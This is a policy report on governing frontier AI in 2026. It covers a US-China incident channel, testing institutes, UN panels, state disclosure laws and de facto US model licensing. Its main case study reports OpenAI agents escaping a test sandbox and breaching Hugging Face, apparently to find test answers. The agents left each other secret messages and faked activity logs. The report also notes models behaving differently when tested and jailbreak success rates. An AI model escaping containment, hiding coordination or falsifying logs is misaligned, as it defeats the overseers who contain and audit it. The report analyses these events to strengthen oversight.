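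Trump's willingness is hard to judge. On the morning of his September talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, he stressed the importance of continuing the AI dialogue, according to China's account in *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (People's Daily, 2026). In November, he and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails". An incident channel fits all of these positions because it doesn't restrict any company. But officials may not build it carefully if they think the president has lost interest.

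Accidents are also embarrassing, and reporting one could reveal what a country's most advanced models can do. Suppose a government loses 1 unit of prestige by admitting an accident and 3 if it is caught hiding one. Reporting is then the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above one third. The hotline between Moscow and Washington was more than twenty years old when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced nothing for more than two days, until after instruments in Sweden had picked up the radiation. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers will often leave traces there, but one that nearly escapes from a laboratory leaves none abroad. The channel will therefore work better for explaining incidents the other side can already see than for revealing near misses, although near misses might give the earliest warning that developers are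 losing control.

Beijing also wants looser chip export controls from these talks, which were among Xi's main requests in September, Roytburg reported. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He was probably referring to those controls. Some experts quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* think tighter controls will make the safety talks harder, and some would even trade looser controls for a safety pact. Washington instead tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

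China could suspend the channel in protest, as it suspended military talks in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander would reduce this risk by keeping export controls off the agenda. That is difficult while the same trade officials handle both subjects, so once the channel exists, it would be safer to have it run by technical staff who do not negotiate tariffs.

### The case for starting small

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that also runs a project on resilient communications between governments in a crisis. Regular contact would address the weakness Campbell described. Officials who exchange a test message every day soon find out if nobody is at the other end. They also learn how their counterparts normally write and how quickly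 they usually reply, so they are less likely to read hostility into an odd phrase or a slow answer.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled partly on the talks about encounters at sea that the two countries' militaries have held since 1998. They find that such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, so regular meetings do not protect a forum from a serious political quarrel. But the two militaries resumed the talks in 2024 without having to redesign them.

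ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that would likewise begin with easy exchanges of information and take on harder subjects later. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, makes a similar case in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He thinks meetings between academics and business leaders are useful but cannot replace direct talks between governments, even if those talks start small.

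The Moscow hotline grew in this way. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and they named the hotline as a means of doing so. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres with standard message formats, and these centres later carried routine notices under arms-control treaties. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow AI development, they would need something similar to ask each other about suspicious data centres. However, the superpowers took eight years after opening the hotline to agree on a duty to use it, and if the shorter forecasts for AI are right, there may not be that much time.

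The two governments could move faster by agreeing early on what counts as an urgent safety concern. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the dialogue establish a way to define such concerns. Officials could start with a short list of events both sides would want to hear about, such as an uncontrolled AI agent in a power grid, and add to it after each exercise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If their officials have not already done so, they could name the two desks, exchange codes and send a first test message before then, without negotiating anything new.

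## Government testing institutes and international scientific panels

If an AI agent breaks into foreign computers, officials need to know what the model behind it can do. The developer knows most about the model but may have reasons to play down the danger, so several governments run their own institutes to test frontier models. International scientific panels instead review published research so that governments can at least argue from the same facts.

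### How an institute tests a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one that is on sale, but an institute needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before its release. What testers can learn also depends on the kind of access they have. Testers who use the public product see only what its safeguards let through. Some developers also lend institutes a version with the safeguards switched off, which shows what a criminal could get from the model by defeating the safeguards. Others share the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that it is cheating on a test.

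The institute then chooses tests for a particular harm. To assess whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, testers might ask it to find the mistake in a failed experiment, or compare novices who have its help with novices who don't. They would learn little from a virology quiz, because knowing facts is different from doing laboratory work. For hacking, they can build a copy of a company's network and count how many steps of an attack an agent completes.

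During the tests, the staff try to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a weak attempt would understate the danger. They give it tools, time and repeated tries, and may have human experts do the same tasks for comparison. They also need a secure test environment that keeps the model from reaching outside systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic has reported four cases of its models reaching other organisations' real systems during similar tests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

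Finally, the institute reports its findings, usually giving the developer the details first so that it can fix faults before anyone exploits them. The public gets a summary or nothing. In July 2025, for example, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws, which looked harmless until the testers combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

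A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since a better prompt or tool might have brought it out. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Tests of safeguards similarly can't prove that no attack would work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tried, but that doing so was getting harder. A successful attack took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

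### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. The funding and staff figures below are from 2024 and 2025, so both institutes may have grown since.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
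| Legal basis | Government decision, with no law of its own | Government decision, with no law of its own |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million, set aside by Congress in 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | Far fewer, with help from other NIST scientists |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with five developers |

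On these figures, the British institute has about eight times as much money, although the companies it tests are mostly American. Even so, its yearly budget is less than 0.05% of what Alphabet plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Britain would lose little if AI progress stalled and the institute turned out to be unnecessary.

CAISI's access to models has improved. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But these developers can stop cooperating, and neither institute can block a release. It is also unclear how CAISI will fit into the White House's newer framework for pre-release access to models, which gives NIST only a consultative role.

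Both institutes used to have "safety" in their names. The British government replaced it with "security" in February 2025 and told the institute to focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, rather than bias or free speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI that June and asked it to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. These changes tied the institutes' work to goals both governments already had, which probably helped the institutes survive a period when few politicians wanted to hear about safety.

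However, an institute meant to promote its own country's industry will have trouble convincing other countries. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A Chinese official could dismiss that result as advertising for American companies. Laboratories in any country can check it because DeepSeek publishes its weights, but outside laboratories can't run the same test on an unreleased American model.

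### The network and its joint tests

Ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name describes a narrower purpose, as the members now concentrate on how to measure what AI can do and no longer present the network as a group of safety bodies.

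The members had completed three joint testing exercises by the end of 2025. The first was a small trial on one of Meta's open models. The second, which Singapore led in early 2025, best shows how hard it is to get comparable results. All the members except the United States took part, and they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get the models to reveal private information, help with violent or non-violent crime, infringe intellectual property or abandon their safety rules. Another AI model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements.

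Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied with the language and the type of harm, which makes scores hard to compare. For example, a model might refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests in Telugu and 85 in French. If the judge mistakes ten of the harmful Telugu answers for refusals and makes no mistakes in French, Telugu scores 90 and French 85, so the model wrongly appears safer in Telugu. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture, that testers should check the judge's instructions more thoroughly, and that human reviewers need clearer guidelines.

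The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on hacking. The participants cared more about finding flaws in their methods than about the models' scores, which made sense because tests of agents depend heavily on the set-up. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each hacking task on any one try. An institute that allows a single try will give it a score of about 10%. An institute that allows ten independent tries and counts any success will give it

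1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the two governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 50%, one would restrict this model and the other would allow it, even though both were following the agreement honestly.

The network is the closest thing governments have built for AI so far to the Group of Scientific Experts, which designed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Like the group, it uses working equipment, repeats its trials and leaves policy to governments. But the group included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, while China is not a member of the network. China has therefore had no part in choosing the methods that the network's members agree on, though those methods may still be good.

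### Reports for all governments

China takes part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, leads the writing. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The United States commented on drafts of that edition but declined to back the final version.

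The UN's counterpart is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. In July it presented its first report in Geneva to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states with companies, academics and campaigners. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel found that agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months and that reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind.

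The table sets these bodies beside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an actual inspectorate.

| | Who takes part | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent experts, with advisers from governments | Reviews published research | Makes no policy recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from every region | Reports once a year, with shorter briefs in between | Covers only non-military AI and must not prescribe policy |
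| UN Global Dialogue | All member states, companies and civil society | Discusses the panel's findings | Has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027 |
| IAEA | Professional inspectors | Visits nuclear sites, measures material and reports violations | Needs a state's consent to an inspection agreement |

Scientists on the panels have no right to see an unreleased model, question a company's staff or demand its records. When the UN panel published a brief in September on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, it probably had to rely on what the companies and outside investigators had disclosed. If a company hid a similar accident, the panel might never hear about it.

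Some of these limits are deliberate. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That seems right for a body that the US and Chinese governments might both one day have to believe. A government that dislikes a recommendation can reject the whole report, but it is harder to reject a measured doubling time. Bengio's role in both projects is harder to defend. It saves effort and keeps the reports consistent, but critics who think he exaggerates the danger can dismiss both.

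The panels are also slow. Some AI abilities double every four to seven months, so a yearly report will be partly out of date when it appears. The shorter briefs help. The one on AI agents came out about two months after the attack it described.

The Global Dialogue achieved less. Before it met, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak about economic growth and AI adoption. In a later discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it too abstract. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that none of these UN initiatives can lead to binding rules.

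### The Security Council session

The UN Security Council can make binding decisions unless one of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoes them. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI spreads dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

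Bengio told the Council that AI agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Slowing down is easier for the companies together than for any one of them alone. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman said decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

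Amodei proposed three steps, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes in most detail:

1. Countries make narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. They build systems for assessing frontier models and checking that other countries are keeping their commitments.
3. They adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and set up a system to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security.

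The ban on biological weapons would be easy for countries to accept because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons by any means. For the same reason, the ban would add little unless it also required governments to make their AI developers test models for this danger. Mutual verification is much harder to agree on, and the convention's members failed to do so in 2001.

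An alert system does not need to wait for a ban or a means of verification. Two days after Amodei spoke, the United States and China announced their bilateral incident channel without agreeing on either. But that channel would not have helped Australia. A global system could start as a list of one contact in each country and a common form for reporting incidents. The form would need a common definition of an AI incident, which Bengio asked the Council for.

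Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that slowing frontier AI development could become "a new form of gatekeeping", in the words of Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). If a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back, he said, safety could turn into a strategy of exclusion. Dar wanted people to control how fast AI capabilities grow, and he wanted every country to have a say. His objection is stronger against American controls on chip exports, which keep hardware from some countries, than against a slowdown by three American companies, which would give everyone else time to catch up. Still, Pakistan would bear some of the risk of a disaster but has no vote on how to prevent one.

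When Hugging Face was attacked, its staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China, Roytburg reported. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, concluded that the greatest danger is "asymmetry," in which attackers have better AI than defenders, or a few companies and countries have better AI than everyone else. He asked for more open-source AI and for a rule requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did during an incident.

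Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so Delangue has an interest in the first request. His experience is good evidence that defenders need capable models without delay, but a developer could instead provide them by approving hospitals, power companies and security teams for versions with fewer restrictions. Approval would have to come before an attack, since Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents in five days. The second request would help other companies recognise a similar attack, though the records might need editing first so that criminals couldn't use them to carry one out.

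The governments disagreed about how much to do together. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, and China's called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The session was only a briefing, so the Council made no decision. But the leaders of two frontier companies said on record, in front of the governments that could regulate them, that they wanted common tests and fast incident reporting.

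### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Two months earlier, China had founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kenya, but no major Western democracy. Eight more soon joined, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

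WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its founding agreement, as Magliveras summarises it, lists functions such as matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source software and aligning technical standards. Reducing risks is one of WAICO's four purposes, but the listed functions don't include testing models or inspecting anything. A council of all the members decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. If all 29 founders ratified the agreement, a quorum would be 20 members, and 14 of those could pass a decision if nobody abstained. But the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so at first two countries could decide for the whole organisation.

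WAICO may matter more than participants in the Brookings discussion thought. They saw it as more of an exercise in appearances than a set of clear commitments. Many of its members have little AI industry and few experts, so they could easily adopt whatever standards come with Chinese training and free Chinese models. Those standards could be sound, but two groups of countries might then use different tests and different definitions of an incident and reject each other's results, which would make later agreements harder. The hacking test shows that scores can differ widely even when nobody is trying to favour one country's models.

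There are early signs of such a split. In July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models, in parallel with the institutes' network. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. Tanner and colleagues report a concern that Pax Silica and WAICO will together encourage countries to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

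But many countries do not want to choose. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues that governments are trying to manage their dependence on both powers. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and also belongs to the network of testing institutes, so its officials could bring methods from one to the other without anyone inviting China or the United States to join anything.

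The British institute and a Chinese laboratory could also compare tests directly by running the same agreed tasks on the same open-weight model and exchanging their scores and settings. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and the computing would cost little. They would need to avoid tasks that could teach either side something dangerous, so they might begin with fraud or simple hacking puzzles, much as the seismologists practised mainly on earthquakes.

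## Disclosure laws and government access to new models

Most testing institutes can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Disclosure laws require developers to give governments certain information. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The EU's rules began to apply in August 2025. Congress has passed no similar law, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used other means to control who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

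### What the laws require

The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents the law as a response to the dilemma that regulating AI early may entrench the wrong rules, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to publish those precautions and report serious incidents, so that later lawmakers have evidence to use.

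The three state laws share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table compares the laws with the EU's AI Act. Some EU entries come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed to show that they comply with the Act.

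| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties fall only on large ones | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same | A summary of training data; most safety documents go only to the regulator |
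| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the regulator can evaluate models itself |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle serious safety risks | None in the act | For staff who handle serious safety risks | Under the EU's general whistleblower rules |
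| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) requires a safety framework to explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could be the most useful documents, because they can cover unreleased models.

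A company must follow its own framework or risk a fine, which turns its voluntary promises into legal duties, as METR explains in a comparison of SB 53 with the EU rules. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise little. But because the frameworks are published, outsiders can check whether companies follow them. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had complied, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

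The state fines are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far less for a leading one. Under the EU rules, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

Only Illinois requires audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever they find. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether it follows its own framework but doesn't assess the framework's quality.

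### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had done it.

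The three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
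4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Nobody has reported any injuries or damage on that scale from the breach, which leaves only deception. According to Mission Local's account of METR's findings, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They did this during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make the agents deceive the company, so a lawyer could argue that the exception does not apply. But Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

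The deadlines in the next table assume that OpenAI realised on 20 July that its models were responsible. The real date is not public.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Would OpenAI have had to report? | To whom | Deadline, if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Probably not | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
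| Illinois SB 315 | No | Probably not | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 23 July |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but without fines | Possibly | European AI Office | 25 July, under the code |

The EU rules come closest to covering the breach, because the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI for late reporting anyway, since its power to do so began only on 2 August.

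New York and Illinois have much shorter reporting deadlines than California, but they copied its definition of an incident, so they would probably have learned no more from OpenAI than California did. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. California does not require public disclosure even when a company must report an incident to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government can tell how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it.

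A wider definition that included internal breaches could have produced an earlier warning. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in early July that its agents had compromised one of its internal systems, and had fixed the flaw by 6 July. It then resumed training, and two days later the agents found another way to coordinate and began looking for targets outside the company. If the reporting period had started on 6 July, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 9 July, around the time the agents began looking for those targets. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public anyway. Even the faster report would have helped only if someone in the state office had understood it at once and asked OpenAI whether the fix was good enough.

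*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have. The breach of OpenAI's own systems would have qualified. But AI agents misbehave in small ways all the time, and a rule that covered everything would produce more reports than the state's few analysts could review. A workable rule might cover only cases where a model got into a system that its developer had meant to keep it out of.

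State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The text of the bill supports him, though he has an interest in saying so. It required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have required yearly outside audits, so California might have had experienced auditors by the time of the breach. Instead, the public had to rely on a review that OpenAI permitted. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded.

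After the breach, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that create standards for independent evaluators and a register of AI auditors.

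On 7 December, legislators introduced several more bills. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He also supports the much more aggressive SB 27, which would limit the compute developers can use for AI research and could cap how fast capabilities advance. AB 1 is the more realistic goal because it extends a law that companies already follow.

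### Cost, secrecy and the patchwork

OpenAI said that tighter security for testing and training had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that tougher rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he thinks they might also be necessary. OpenAI made the same argument about smaller rivals in 2025, when it was trying to avoid state rules. The revenue threshold addresses most of this concern, because a frontier developer below it has to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about its models but needs no safety framework or audit. Illinois also gives a developer that crosses the threshold at least 90 days before its first audit duty begins.

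Secrecy is a more serious problem. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. From 1 January 2027, California must give its legislature an anonymized summary of incidents each year, according to the State of California. With so few companies covered, the state may have to make the summary vague to keep it anonymous. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

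Some of this secrecy is justified, because companies will report more candidly if their rivals cannot read the reports. American pilots, for example, report near misses confidentially to NASA rather than to the agency that can take away their licences. But California could publish the number and type of reports it receives without revealing anyone's secrets.

Employees are another source of information, though the laws protect few of them. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents leaving messages for each other might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protection. New York's final law dropped the whistleblower protection and audit requirement that earlier drafts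 had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Companies also complain that they must follow a different law in each state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. That seems right for incident reports, since a developer that sends the same form to all three states within 72 hours will normally meet every deadline. The laws also provide for developers to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, once one exists.

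Congress has not required AI developers to report to a federal agency. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cited the Hugging Face breach and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The broader Great American AI Act would set up a federal framework and override state laws on AI development for three years. In December it was still a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by the time the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. If Congress then overrides the state laws before a federal agency is ready to take reports, it will remove the only duty to report that American developers have.

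### Licensing without a licensing law

The White House moved faster than Congress. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order also told them to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Lawfare reported that the White House called off the signing after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The final order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing".

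Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it had to cut off all users. The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

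On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The company said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. A developer may decline to submit its model, but after seeing the government take a competitor's models off the market by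 letter, it has good reason to ask permission first.

RANE warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A fixed review period is less harmful than it sounds, as long as developers can keep working during it. A 30-day review would make every model 30 days late, but the delay would not grow with each release. Unpredictable interventions are worse because companies cannot plan for them.

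The more serious objection is that officials have too much discretion. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order to Anthropic a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the executive order continues the administration's habit of avoiding ordinary rule-making. Anthropic's case shows the danger, because the company was already fighting the Department of War in court when it received the letter.

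These events fit Winter and Bullock's warning that a government will intervene in powerful AI whether or not it has prepared, and that an unprepared one will do it badly. With a published threshold and an agreed procedure, the Commerce Department might have asked for a specific safeguard instead of cutting off every user. But the government already had CAISI and a new order on access to models, and it still chose to send a letter. Expertise does not help much if officials can ignore it, so the case supports early rules that bind the government as well as companies. The rules could require written reasons for blocking a model, set a time limit on the block and let the company appeal quickly to a court. That June, Amodei similarly argued that any power to block models should come with safeguards against political favouritism.

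The classified test could be a useful start. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system could build on the test because it can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but that does not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or what a company can do if it disagrees.

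### A committee and faster hiring

Nick Marsh, who has worked closely with Kokotajlo's group, thinks Congress should set up a joint select committee on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It would bring together the best-informed members of the House and Senate for two years, with their own specialist staff. The committee could hold hearings and subpoena AI companies for testimony and confidential information. Marsh argues that the existing science and commerce committees are too large and overburdened to do this, and that AI affects the work of every other committee.

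In 2026, members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records about the Hugging Face breach, with little success, Mission Local reported. Such a committee could have issued a subpoena, which would have been harder to refuse. It could also ask officials in closed session how the unpublished access framework works. Congress could create the committee without the president's signature, and it would cost little more than its staff's salaries. If it began work in January 2027, it would finish around the start of 2029, just after the median date Kokotajlo gave in July for fully automated AI research. However, it could only order companies to answer questions, and its members might use the hearings mainly to attract attention.

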